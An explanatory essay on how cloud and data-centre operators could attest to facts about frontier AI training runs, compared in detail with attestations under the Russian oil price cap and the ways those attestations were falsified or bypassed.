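# Attestation by compute providers: how cloud and data-centre operators vouch for frontier AI training, and how far they can be believed

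## What a compute provider can vouch for

A compute provider is a firm that owns or operates AI chips and makes their computing power available to customers or its own staff. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead the market. An attestation is a signed statement of fact, made by a party to a transaction, that others may rely on. Compute providers attest to facts about the work their chips do, such as who rented them, how much computing the customer used, and whether the job was training a large AI model. US export rules already require some data-centre operators to make some statements of this kind, but most other forms of attestation by compute providers are still proposals.

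Governments take an interest because computing power is the easiest ingredient of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to count. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run inconspicuously. It adds that owners can withhold chips, unlike algorithms and data sets, which anyone can copy, and that a chip's output can be quantified. The paper concedes that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people do, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, far too few to be covered by any rule aimed at giant training runs.

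### From chip to workload

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides the supply chain into four steps, in which some companies design AI chips, others fabricate them, others install them to provide computing, and others use that computing to build or run AI systems. Other companies act as sellers between these steps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips leave Nvidia, the dominant designer. Some buyers deal with Nvidia directly, some deal with server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and others buy through a few big distributors, which pass the chips to a scattered worldwide network of resellers. One company may own the data-centre building, own the chips inside it and sell cloud time on them, or three companies may divide these roles. Resellers also sell cloud time. The customer at the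 end of the chain runs a workload, which is any computing job, such as training a model or serving a finished one.

| Link in the chain | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its own orders; the cryptographic identity built into each chip | Where a chip goes after a resale |
| Server builder | The buyer, the order, the delivery address | The later life of the server |
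| Distributor or hardware reseller | The seller before it and the buyer after it | The workload, and often the final user |
| Data-centre operator | Racks, power draw, volume of network traffic | The tenant's customers and their code |
| Cloud provider | Account, payment, number and type of chips, hours of use, often chip utilisation | Code, data and settings of the run; the customer's chips at other firms |
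| Reseller of cloud time | The contract with the end customer | The machines |
| Customer | The whole workload | Very little, but it is the party under scrutiny |

Cloud providers can see most of what a regulator would want to know, but outsiders can check almost none of it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from the very large cloud firms, and none would or could say how many chips were in each region. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which made the main case for giving cloud providers a regulatory role, reports that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates and meters its customers' use.

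### One sentence and what stands behind it

Suppose a cloud firm signs a statement that customer X did not train a model with more than 10^26 operations on its chips in the past year. This signed statement is an attestation, and its credibility depends on what the firm checked before signing and what it stands to lose if the statement is false.

Reporting differs from vouching. A firm that sends X's monthly chip-hours to a ministry because a rule requires it has vouched for nothing about training, and the ministry draws its own conclusion. In an audit, an outsider examines the firm's records and procedures, for instance by comparing the allocation logs for X with the bills. A firm can pass an audit even if the statement it vouched for is false. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the steps by which a firm establishes who a customer is, who owns it and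 what it wants the service for. The auditor would confirm that the firm carried out the steps as official guidance requires, so a customer whose forgeries were good enough to pass the check would not be caught by the audit either.

Verification means using evidence that the cloud firm does not control, such as an inspector's own meter on the power line, to find out whether X trained the model. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, defines it as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party", and Heim and colleagues call providers the verifiers of their customers. This usage obscures the difference between verifying a claim and passing on the result. When the cloud firm compares X's declaration with its own billing meter, it does verify X's claim, because X cannot tamper with the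 meter. But the ministry that receives the result cannot see the meter, so for the ministry the result is another attestation.

In hardware attestation, a chip produces a cryptographic signature that identifies the hardware and the software running on it. The chips that X rented would sign a statement of which programs they ran, so the ministry would depend less on the word of anyone at the cloud firm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what such signatures might one day establish, including that a run stayed under a compute threshold. According to the paper, they are not ready for this use because present versions suit jobs on a single chip, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands.

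### Which claims are hard

The sentence about X bundles several claims together, and a provider needs different evidence for each.

**Who the customer is.** Providers already collect names, bank details, tax numbers and the network addresses customers log in from. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of this routine data, but think identity checks are feasible for the few who rent at frontier scale, if providers adopt banks' enhanced procedures. These can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer's beneficial owner (whoever ultimately owns or controls it). The attestation form that Avellar and Grunewald sketch for chip exporters would have the exporter confirm only that it screened the customer against the official lists, verified the beneficial ownership and resolved any warning signs. These statements describe the exporter's own conduct and don't guarantee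 that the customer is genuine.

**Where the chips are.** An honest provider knows where its own machines are, while a chip seller has to trace them through other people's paperwork and an inspector has to visit. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing equipment during inspections.

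**How much computing the customer used.** This sounds more technical than identity, and yet the provider's evidence is better. Heim and colleagues rate billing data, meaning which hardware a customer had and for how many hours, as very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. (The provider can alter it, which is a separate worry.)

A provider that doesn't read a customer's code has to infer whether a job was training, because the same chip-hours can go into one large training run, dozens of small ones, or serving a finished model to the public. It can classify the workload from outside signs, such as the GPU supply current that Kimpson (2026) recorded in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. This classification gives only a likelihood, and a customer may try to disguise the job.

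Some rules depend on what data a training run used, or on whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues found that a provider cannot currently confirm either without direct access to the customer's code or data. The provider's terms of service generally bar it from looking at these unless the customer agrees, the law compels it or maintaining the cluster requires it.

The "not" in the sentence about X adds a further difficulty, because a denial covers everything the customer might have run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a method by which an operator could prove to an auditor that no undeclared workloads ran on a given cluster, but undeclared chips are outside its scope. Similarly, a provider can vouch only for what did not run on its own chips.

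### Counting the operations

The claim about quantity rests on one multiplication:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The peak rate is the most operations the chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that peak a real job achieves. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, which required developers to report training runs that used more operations than that.

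A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the class of Nvidia's H100, delivers 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Completing it in 90 days (2,160 hours) would take about 32,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching the same threshold takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, nearly twice the earlier figure of 32,000. The lower utilisation explains only a small part of the gap, as it raises 32,000 chips to about 38,000. The rest must come from a lower peak rate, which their numbers imply is about 6.3 × 10^14. The choice of assumptions matters to anyone who has to sign an attestation, because a customer using 45,000 chips for 90 days is well over the threshold under the first set and comfortably below it under the second.

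A provider can avoid this dispute by assuming that the chips never paused. At 100% utilisation and the higher peak rate, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, or 13,000 chips for 90 days. A customer that rented less than this cannot have crossed the threshold on those chips, and the provider can establish this from its billing records alone. The peak rate must match the number format in use, because an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the customer rented more, the provider has to measure how much computation the chips performed. Heim and colleagues call this an "empirical" estimate, as distinct from the "theoretical" one, and list data it could use: counters inside the chip that record executed instructions, the flow of data to and from its memory, traffic between machines, and power consumption. Even the measured figure is an upper limit for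 any single training run, because some of the operations may have served other work.

The formula does not add up use across providers. Suppose X trains on 32,000 chips at one provider for 22 days, copies the partly trained model to a second provider, and repeats this until it has used four. Each provider logs about 2.5 × 10^25 operations and can truthfully sign that X stayed under the threshold on its chips, even though the whole training run used about 10^26. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, because 32,000 chips working together would stand out on the first day. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the cumulative FLOP that a cloud firm supplies to each customer, and adding a platform where providers share such information, much as banks do to combat fraud.

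### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues give the compute provider four jobs, including securer and record keeper. As a securer, it protects the customer's model and data from theft. Heim and colleagues consider current practice at security-conscious providers good enough against opportunists but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider retains records of who used which machines and when. It largely does this already for billing, and the records would help investigators trace a harmful system to its makers.

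As a verifier, the provider checks what customers declare. In the paper's example, a developer tells the provider that it used its chips to train several smaller models, which would put it under lighter rules than training one large model. The provider compares this claim with the actual pattern of use and flags any mismatch for investigation. As an enforcer, the provider refuses service or cuts it off. Providers can easily close an account and routinely do so, but they currently can't block a particular model because they can't see which model a customer is running.

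The paper treats reporting to government separately from all four. It suggests that a provider should often keep its records until an authority with legal grounds asks for them, and that proactive reporting would suit cases such as very large training runs.

An attestation about a customer draws mainly on record keeping and verification. A provider needs both, because records alone support claims about chip-hours and little else, and an auditor cannot examine a check that left no records. Enforcement duties can discourage a provider from reporting a violation, because it may then have to cut off a customer whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The provider would confirm the notification before granting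 access to the chips, when a refusal can still prevent the run.

Heim and his co-authors present all this as a conceptual model, not a finished policy. They also extend it to companies that train on their own chips, which would then vouch for themselves.

### Why regulators recruit private firms

The idea of putting such duties on third parties is much older than cloud computing. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on private parties who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He called this gatekeeper liability, and his standard cases were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Compute providers closely fit this description in one respect, because a customer without its own chips cannot train a model if nobody will rent it any. But they are not mere bystanders.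 Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have partnerships with Anthropic, so each of these providers gains when its partner trains more. Accountants are also paid by their clients, but few have as much at stake in a single client.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) treats regulation as a relationship among a regulator, an intermediary and a target. It names four assets a regulator might want from the intermediary, which are operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy. Compute providers have plenty of the first two, since they have the meters, the engineers and access to the machines. There are also far fewer of them than there are banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces chip export controls, is short of money and works with outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the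 $450 million requested for it in 2027 would be enough, so they favour methods that rely on private firms.

A compute provider's weak point is its independence from the customers it vouches for. Abbott and Levi-Faur warn that an intermediary that is independent on paper may lose that independence in practice if it relies on the party it oversees for resources, and a cloud firm depends on its customers' fees. They cite the credit rating agencies, which regulators had authorised to assess the risk of financial instruments and which failed spectacularly in the financial crisis. They also cite a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had certified shortly before a disastrous fire in 2012.

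In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo examines rules that oblige large firms to police the companies they deal with. The firms write inspection rights into their contracts and punish violators. He thinks this is a promising tool for regulators who lack resources, but that designing it badly would create a large area of unaccountable authority. That risk could arise in computing if Google had to inspect large training runs, because Google Cloud serves Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own.

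## How the Russian oil price cap used attestations

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia began using the shipping industry to enforce a price cap on Russian oil. Western insurers, shipowners, brokers and banks could keep serving tankers of Russian crude only if the buyer had paid no more than $60 a barrel. Most of these firms never see what the buyer paid, so the coalition let them rely on a signed attestation from someone closer to the sale and promised not to punish them if it turned out to be false. The scheme has run for nearly four years, a track record that most proposals for compute attestation lack.

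### A ban with an exception

The price cap is legally an exception to a ban. According to the European Commission's *Oil Price Cap* (2024), a set of official answers to firms' questions, it stems from a September 2022 agreement among G7 finance ministers to prohibit services that support the sea transport of Russian oil unless the oil sold at or below a set price. The cap on crude took effect on 5 December 2022. Caps on refined products followed two months later, at $100 a barrel for more expensive fuels such as diesel and $45 for cheaper ones such as fuel oil.

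The American rules cover trading and commodities brokering, financing, shipping, insurance, customs brokering and flagging (registering a ship under a country's flag), according to the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2023). Insurance gives the coalition most of its leverage. The London think tank Chatham House explains that a tanker needs cover against accidents, including environmental damage, and that only a few companies in the world, almost all of them in coalition countries, can carry risks of that size. A refiner outside the coalition could still pay more than the cap for Russian crude, but it would then have to find a ship and an insurer outside the coalition.

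The cap applies to the price of the oil alone. It excludes freight, insurance and customs costs, which the seller must invoice separately at commercially reasonable rates. The cap applies from loading, covers any resale at sea, and ends once the oil has cleared customs outside Russia. If someone then ships the crude out again unrefined, the cap applies again. Refining the crude ends the cap permanently, because the product no longer counts as Russian.

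Some contracts had no single price that a buyer could compare with the cap. Many used an average of market prices over a period, and the European Commission warned that the parties might have to renegotiate them. For a price in another currency, the Commission prescribed the average exchange rate over the 30 days before the parties agreed the price.

### One cargo and its paperwork

Suppose that in March 2024, when the cap was still $60 throughout the coalition, a trading company buys 700,000 barrels of Russian crude at a Baltic port for $58 a barrel. It sells the cargo to an Indian refiner for $60 a barrel, plus $9 for freight, insurance and other costs. Both sales comply with the cap. The trader pays $40.6 million for the oil, and the refiner pays $48.3 million for the delivered cargo.

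The official guidance sorts the firms involved with this cargo into three tiers, based on how much access they normally have to price information. The EU splits the third tier in two.

| Tier | Firms | Normal access to the price | What they must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traders and commodities brokers; under EU guidance, also refiners | Direct | Invoices, contracts or proof of payment, with other costs itemised |
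| 2 | Banks financing the trade, ship's agents, customs brokers | Sometimes | The same documents where practicable, otherwise a signed attestation |
| 3 (EU: 3A) | Shipowners, insurers, flag registries | None | A signed attestation for each loading |
| 3 (EU: 3B) | Reinsurers | None | An attestation, or a policy clause excluding oil sold above the cap |

The trader keeps its contract with the Russian seller, the invoice for $58 and the proof of payment. A bank that finances this cargo will ask for those papers, which such lenders routinely collect. If the bank has only given the trader a general credit line, a signed attestation is enough. The ship's agent at the loading port may also ask for the invoice, but an agent who works for the shipowner often cannot get it and accepts an attestation instead.

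The shipowner asks the trader to sign an attestation. OFAC wants this done before the tanker loads, while the EU allows up to 30 days afterwards. The shipowner then signs one for its insurer, typically a protection and indemnity club, in which shipowners insure one another against liabilities such as oil spills. The club and the flag registry each have 30 days from loading to obtain it. The European Commission confirms that none of these attestations has to include a price.

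In OFAC's sample attestation, the signer confirms that it has price information showing that the oil sold at or below the cap or, if it could not practicably get this, that it has a signed attestation from someone else. Another option covers cargoes with a special licence. The club in this example may therefore hold the shipowner's statement that the shipowner holds the trader's statement. By the time the cargo reaches India, half a dozen firms have a file on it, but every file relies on the trader's documents, so the extra signatures would not expose an invoice that the trader had forged.

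A resale at sea can also leave the files out of date. If the trader sells the cargo mid-voyage to another company for $70 a barrel, the sale breaks the cap. But the European Commission does not require the shipowner to get a new attestation from the buyer unless the oil moves to another ship, so the trader's attestation, which was true when signed, stays in the shipowner's file.

A compute provider would be like the trader when attesting to chip-hours, but more like the insurer when attesting to what a customer was training.

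Firms must keep their records for five years. The EU does not require routine reporting; firms hold the records so that national authorities can examine them later, much as Heim and colleagues suggest for most cloud records. American firms must also refuse any transaction that breaks the cap and report it to OFAC.

### What the safe harbour protects

US sanctions law can impose strict liability, which means a firm may be penalised for a breach it did not know about. An insurer that cannot see the price would therefore risk a penalty on every Russian cargo it covered. The safe harbour removes this risk for a firm that reasonably relied on the required documents in good faith, kept them, and carried out the checks customary in its industry. OFAC does not prescribe specific wording for the attestation.

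A firm loses this protection if it knew, or had reason to know, that a document was false or that the oil had sold above the cap. The protection does not cover anyone who knowingly supplies a false attestation or hides the real price in a side deal, and they may face civil or criminal action. EU law gives similar protection through a general rule that firms are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking sanctions. A non-EU ship whose operator knowingly carried oil sold above the cap loses EU services for Russian cargoes, but only for 90 days after unloading.

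It is less clear how much suspicion amounts to "reason to know". In Insurance Journal's *Ship Insurers Warn of Russian Oil Price Cap Evasion* (2023), Lars Lange, secretary general of the International Union of Marine Insurance, described receiving an attestation while knowing that "something different is happening in the background". OFAC frames the exception around particular documents and particular oil, so an insurer probably does not lose the safe harbour by distrusting the trade in general. But under the revised guidance, an insurer that has doubts about a specific cargo, or sees press reports of a violation, should ask for more information. If the customer refuses, the insurer must tell OFAC and stop doing business with that customer.

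This arrangement gives an insurer a strong reason to collect attestations but little reason to investigate them. The insurer is protected as long as it has an attestation and no reason to doubt it. If it investigates and finds nothing, its legal position hardly improves, and if it finds a problem, it loses the customer.

### Why the coalition did not rely on inspection

The European Commission says the cap is meant to keep Russian oil flowing to the world market, reduce upward pressure on energy prices, and cut Russia's revenue. An outright ban on services might have cut revenue further, but at the risk of taking a lot of oil off the market. Strict liability without a safe harbour could also have reduced supply, because cautious insurers would have refused Russian cargoes. Attestation let insurers keep covering those cargoes, and no tanker had to wait for an official to approve its cargo.

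Inspecting the ships would not have revealed much about the price, because an inspector can measure the quantity and grade of the oil on a tanker, but the price is in a contract kept elsewhere. Mike Salthouse of the insurer NorthStandard pointed out in Insurance Journal that when oil sells above the cap, the exporter and the buyer both have an interest in hiding the true price. A cargo can also change hands several times before it arrives. To check the price, an official would need the traders' books and bank records, and some of the intermediaries are in places such as Hong Kong, outside the coalition's jurisdiction.

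Cargo inspectors have no formal role in enforcing the cap, because neither OFAC nor the European Commission counts inspection as a restricted service. A surveyor can therefore test a cargo of Russian crude sold at any price without asking for an attestation.

### From annual promises to voyage records

At first, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, an insurer could collect an attestation once a year, when the customer renewed its policy. The customer was therefore making a promise before anyone had planned the voyages or agreed the prices.

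This did little harm while Russian crude was cheap. GTR's *Western involvement in Russian oil trade "significant" despite price cap* reports on a 2023 paper from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which said the cap had so far been "irrelevant" because Russia could not sell Urals, its main export grade, for more than $60 anyway. In April 2023 a rise in world prices took Urals over the cap. An annual attestation already in an insurer's file would not have shown the change. The Peterson researchers estimated that Western-owned or Western-insured ships carried at least 24 million barrels sold above the cap in the first four months of the year, probably with the help of falsified records.

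The US and the EU changed the rule in December 2023, effective February 2024. Shipowners, insurers and ship's agents now need a new attestation each time a tanker loads Russian oil, including from another ship. Each attestation covers one cargo, so an investigator can compare it with market prices at the time. It still does little to prevent violations, because an insurer may receive it up to 30 days after loading, when the tanker is well on its way.

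The coalition also began to require itemised costs. Because the cap covers only the oil, a seller can charge more than the cap and disguise the excess as freight. If the Indian refiner receives an invoice for a single delivered price of $75 a barrel, it doesn't show whether the oil cost $60 and the transport $15, or the oil $66 and the transport $9. In April 2023 US officials told traders to invoice these costs separately. Since February 2024 traders have had to keep a breakdown and supply it to other firms in the chain on request, within 30 days under the EU rules. The European Commission lists what the breakdown should contain, including port dues and the cost of ship-to-ship transfers. EU reinsurers and banks that provide only general credit are exempt.

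The trader still supplies the breakdown and can falsify it. But an insurer that receives a freight charge can compare it with other shipowners' quotes for the same route, and OFAC treats commercially unreasonable charges as a sign of evasion. This moves the scheme slightly from attestation towards verification, because the insurer now has a figure to check, which a signature alone did not provide.

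### A cap that follows the market

The remaining fault was in the number itself. A cap of $60 does nothing when Russian crude sells for $55, however honest the paperwork. In July 2025 the EU decided to lower the cap to $47.60 from September and to revise it regularly thereafter. UNN's *EU lowers price cap on Russian oil*, citing the EU's Official Journal, gives the formula:

new cap = 0.85 × average market price of Russian crude over 22 weeks

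The EU repeats the calculation every six months and keeps the existing cap if the result is within 5% of it. The first review produced $44.10, which implies an average market price of about $51.90. Because $44.10 was 7% below the old cap, the EU lowered the cap to that level from 1 February 2026.

The same formula raises the cap when oil prices rise. By July 2026, with war in Iran, the next revision would have raised it to $58, according to Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026). The permitted price would have gone up when buyers were already paying Russia more. On 23 July EU governments agreed to freeze the cap instead, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* reports. *EU to Freeze Russian Oil Price Cap for 1 Year* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, attributes the one-year term to Ursula von der Leyen,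 the Commission's president. Governments suspended the regular reviews after they had changed the cap once.

Changes to the cap also make attestations harder to interpret. When Britain cut its cap to $44.10 a barrel, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, gave firms until 16 April 2026 to complete earlier contracts priced at up to $47.60. In March, a tanker could be carrying $46 oil legally or illegally, depending on the date of the contract. An attestation that mentions only "the cap" does not show which limit the signer meant.

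### The rules in late 2026

| | Cap on crude | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $44.10, frozen in July 2026 | For each voyage since February 2024 |
| UK | $44.10 since 31 January 2026 | A condition of the Oil Price Cap General Licence |
| US | $60, on press evidence | A condition of the safe harbour; for each voyage since February 2024 |

The EU's changes of 2025 and 2026, as UNN and Hürriyet Daily News describe them, altered the level of the cap but not the paperwork. In November 2026, von der Leyen announced a further sanctions package that would ban tankers insured in Russia. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* lists no change to the cap among the package's measures.

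Britain followed the EU in lowering the cap twice. OFSI's *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance* records the first cut, from $60 to $47.60, in September 2025. When OFSI announced the second cut, to $44.10, it reminded firms that the attestation and reporting requirements still applied. British firms can rely on the price exception only under a licence that imposes these requirements, so they have more to report than their EU counterparts.

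The American position is less certain. A new US cap requires a formal determination by the Treasury Secretary. *ЕС свали тавана на руския петрол до 44 долара за барел*, published by the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg in January 2026, reported that the G7 countries had kept the cap at $60. This was wrong about Britain and Canada, which had both lowered theirs, but it is consistent with the United States having made no change. If the US cap is still $60, an American insurer can legally cover a cargo sold at $55 and a British one cannot, though both could receive an attestation with the same wording.

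The US has gone much further on diesel. On 9 October 2026 it issued a licence permitting transactions related to the sale, delivery and import of Russian diesel until 7 April 2027, according to The Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026). Read literally, the licence covers diesel at any price, so US insurers of these cargoes would not need a price attestation under American rules. The $100 cap still applies to EU and British firms, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call*.

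*US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (The National, 2026) reports that Brent, the international benchmark, closed at $105.80 a barrel on 15 October, more than twice the EU and British cap. Russian crude does not necessarily fetch the Brent price, but the gap indicates how far a seller who stays within the cap may have to undercut the market. Many sellers avoid the cap by using ships outside the scheme. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, estimates that tankers owned or insured in the G7 and allied countries carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil that month, which means no Western shipowner or insurer had to obtain an attestation for the other 63%.

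## How oil attestations were falsified and bypassed

Urals crude sold for an average of $69.90 a barrel in August 2026, about $26 above the EU and British price cap of $44.10. Tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries still carried 34% of Russia's crude exports that month, according to Wickenden and Levi's *August 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026), written for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). The European and British owners and insurers needed attestations that the oil had sold at or below the cap. Sellers would have had to give up more than a third of the market price on every cargo for all of these attestations to be true, so it is much more likely that many were false.

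### A false price on the form

A trader who sells oil for $75 a barrel can sign an attestation that it sold for $60. Benjamin Hilgenstock, an economist at the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), called this "attestation fraud". He told bne IntelliNews (2023) that it was widespread because enforcement was minimal, penalties were inadequate and nobody had to produce the original contract.

Outsiders cannot read the attestations, which stay in private files, so researchers have looked for cargoes sold above the price cap with a Western ship, insurer or trader involved. In *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2023) used Russian customs records of the value and volume of each crude export. They calculated an average price of $73.70 a barrel for the first four weeks of the cap, when the published price of Urals was about $52.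 They thought the published figures relied on surveys of traders and on the old European trade, and so missed some of what China and India were paying.

Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2023), in *Russian Oil Exports Under International Sanctions*, extended the work to March 2023. The prices by route, which gCaptain (2023) published for the later period, differ widely:

| Export route | 5–31 December 2022, $ per barrel | January–March 2023, $ per barrel |
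|---|---|---|
| All crude | 73.70 | 58.62 |
| Baltic ports | 59.86 | 43.59 |
| Black Sea ports | 63.34 | 47.89 |
| Arctic ports | 79.31 | 67.64 |
| Pacific ports | 82.24 | 73.14 |
| Druzhba pipeline to Europe | 62.98 | 45.36 |
| Pipelines to China | 80.91 | 70.23 |

The average price of about $74, which attracted the most attention, is a poor measure of fraud. Pipelines carried about a third of the crude in the December records, and pipeline oil needs no tanker or marine insurer. Some of the seaborne oil was still going to the EU under older contracts. Baltic cargoes averaged slightly less than the cap. According to Bloomberg's *Russia Sold Oil Far Above Price Cap, Researchers Say*, the researchers also acknowledged that invoice dates might not match payment or delivery dates.

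The evidence from Kozmino, Russia's main Pacific oil port, is much stronger. Of 83 sales there in the four weeks, 65 were at $80 to $90 a barrel. Babina and her colleagues estimated that about half of the Pacific oil travelled with Sovcomflot, the Russian state shipping company, or on other tankers outside the cap. The rest used Western shipping services and should have complied. In the first quarter of 2023, 96% of the oil from Kozmino sold for more than $60, and over half of the shipments used some kind of G7 service. At least 46% of the trade must therefore have sold above $60 and used a G7 service, though this is approximate because the first figure counts barrels and the second counts voyages. For many cargoes, Russian customs probably had one price on file while a Western insurer had an attestation implying a lower one.

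Global Witness (2023), a campaign group, reached a similar result with different data. It identified just under 60 shipments of ESPO crude, totalling more than 40 million barrels, that left Kozmino for China in December and January. ESPO's market price averaged $76 a barrel over the two months and never fell below $68. Greek-owned ships took 19% of the cargoes, and at least 42% travelled on tankers with British or European insurance. Global Witness concluded that the cap should have applied to as many as half of the cargoes, or about 20 million barrels worth $1.5 billion.

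That is an upper estimate. Global Witness checked the insurance as of February 2023, after some of the voyages had ended, and it used market prices, whereas Babina and her colleagues had invoices. But even on the cheapest day, a buyer would have needed a discount of $8 a barrel to comply.

The Peterson Institute estimated that 24 million barrels were sold above the cap on Western-linked ships in the first four months of 2023. GTR reports that the institute examined 103 million barrels, of which just under half used Western services. Of the roughly 50 million barrels that therefore needed attestations, it had no price for 23 million and could confirm compliance for only about 3 million. The 103 million barrels amount to less than 0.9 million a day, which is close to what the customs records show leaving the Pacific ports alone. The estimate therefore probably omits the larger Baltic and Black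 Sea trade, where prices were then below the cap.

That changed in mid-July 2023, when Urals rose well above $60. KSE researchers warned in Global Trade Review's *Prepare for price cap fraud as oil prices rise, maritime sector warned* that Russia did not have enough tankers of its own to carry so much oil outside the scheme. They expected sellers to use more false attestations to get Western ships.

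In September, Western insurers received documents indicating compliance with the price limits for 137 of 300 tankers at eight Russian ports, according to Lloyd's List's *Shipowners and insurers rely on unscrutinised attestations*. Assessed prices were then $22 a barrel above the limits, so a seller who complied would have received about $15 million less than the assessed value of a 700,000-barrel cargo. Some sellers may have accepted a discount to secure a good ship, and contract prices can differ from assessed prices, but it is hard to believe that all 137 cargoes were sold within the limits.

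### Hiding the price in the freight

A seller can disguise part of the oil's price as freight by using a shipping company in its own group. Suppose the oil is worth $75 a barrel and the voyage to India costs $10 a barrel. The seller invoices the oil at $60, and the shipping company charges $25 for freight.

| Per barrel | Honest invoice | Inflated freight |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | $75 | $60 |
| Freight | $10 | $25 |
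| Total the refiner pays | $85 | $85 |
| Actual cost of the voyage | $10 | $10 |
| Left for the seller's side | $75 | $75 |

The shipping company keeps $15 a barrel, or $10.5 million on 700,000 barrels. The refiner has no reason to complain because it pays the same total. The trader can attest to a price of $60 and support it with a real invoice and bank transfer, which makes this method harder to detect than a plain lie about the price.

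The itemised breakdown that traders now have to keep would show the $25. An insurer could tell that it was inflated only by knowing what the voyage should have cost, which was changing fast after the invasion. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024), in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, calculate that the discount on Urals grew by $32 a barrel between January 2022 and March 2023. They attribute nearly half of this, about $15, to the higher cost of shipping oil to India instead of Europe. This genuine increase was as large as the hidden profit in the example, so a high freight bill alone was weak evidence that the charge had been inflated.

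There is little direct evidence for this method. In March 2023 Urals cost about $18 a barrel more on arrival than at the Russian port. The KSE researchers told Bloomberg that they could only "speculate" that some of the difference ended up in Russia. Customs records don't show whether it did, because buyers paid for transport separately on nearly all seaborne sales, and the recorded price would not include any hidden profit.

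Kilian and his co-authors reject the theory as an explanation for the low prices of early 2023, because a seller who wanted only to satisfy a $60 cap had no reason to invoice Baltic oil at $44. This is a good objection for those months, but a weaker one after July 2023, when Urals was above the cap and a seller could gain by billing the excess as freight.

### Traders beyond the coalition's reach

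Signing a false attestation is risky only for those a coalition government can punish. Babina and her colleagues found that Russian companies at Kozmino sold largely to traders in the United Arab Emirates and East Asia, although 85% of the oil was bound for China. A trader in Dubai can sign the attestation there and hire a Greek tanker with British insurance. If the attested price is false, the safe harbour protects the shipowner and insurer, and the trader is outside the coalition's jurisdiction. Each further resale adds a contract that an investigator would have to obtain from another firm outside that jurisdiction.

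New companies make it hard to establish even who sold the oil. Kpler, a commodity database, listed the Geneva firm Paramount Energy and Commodities SA as the seller of a quarter of the ESPO that Global Witness studied. But Russian customs data showed that from June 2022, soon after Western governments announced sanctions on Russian oil, a Dubai company with almost the same name had replaced the Geneva firm as the exporter in regular ESPO trades.

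The cap would not bind the Dubai company if it had no European employees, did no business in Europe and had no European parent. Dubai's registries do not require companies to disclose their owners, so Global Witness could not tell whether the company met these conditions. Global Witness did not allege a breach, and it understood Paramount's position to be that the Dubai company was complying with sanctions.

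KSE proposed that governments publish a list of established traders based in the G7 and EU and accept attestations only from them, so that every signer would have something to lose from lying. A shipowner without an attestation from a listed trader would face legal action and lose its insurance. But a seller that couldn't find a willing trader on the list could still use a ship that needs no attestation.

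### Tankers that need no attestation

The shadow fleet consists mostly of old tankers with obscure owners and no Western insurance. A seller who uses these tankers needs no attestation, much as a developer whose chips are outside a compute regime would need none. Using them can be legal. The International Group of P&I Clubs (2024), whose twelve members insure about 87% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, told the British parliament that owners with no G7 connection may carry Russian oil at any price their own laws allow.

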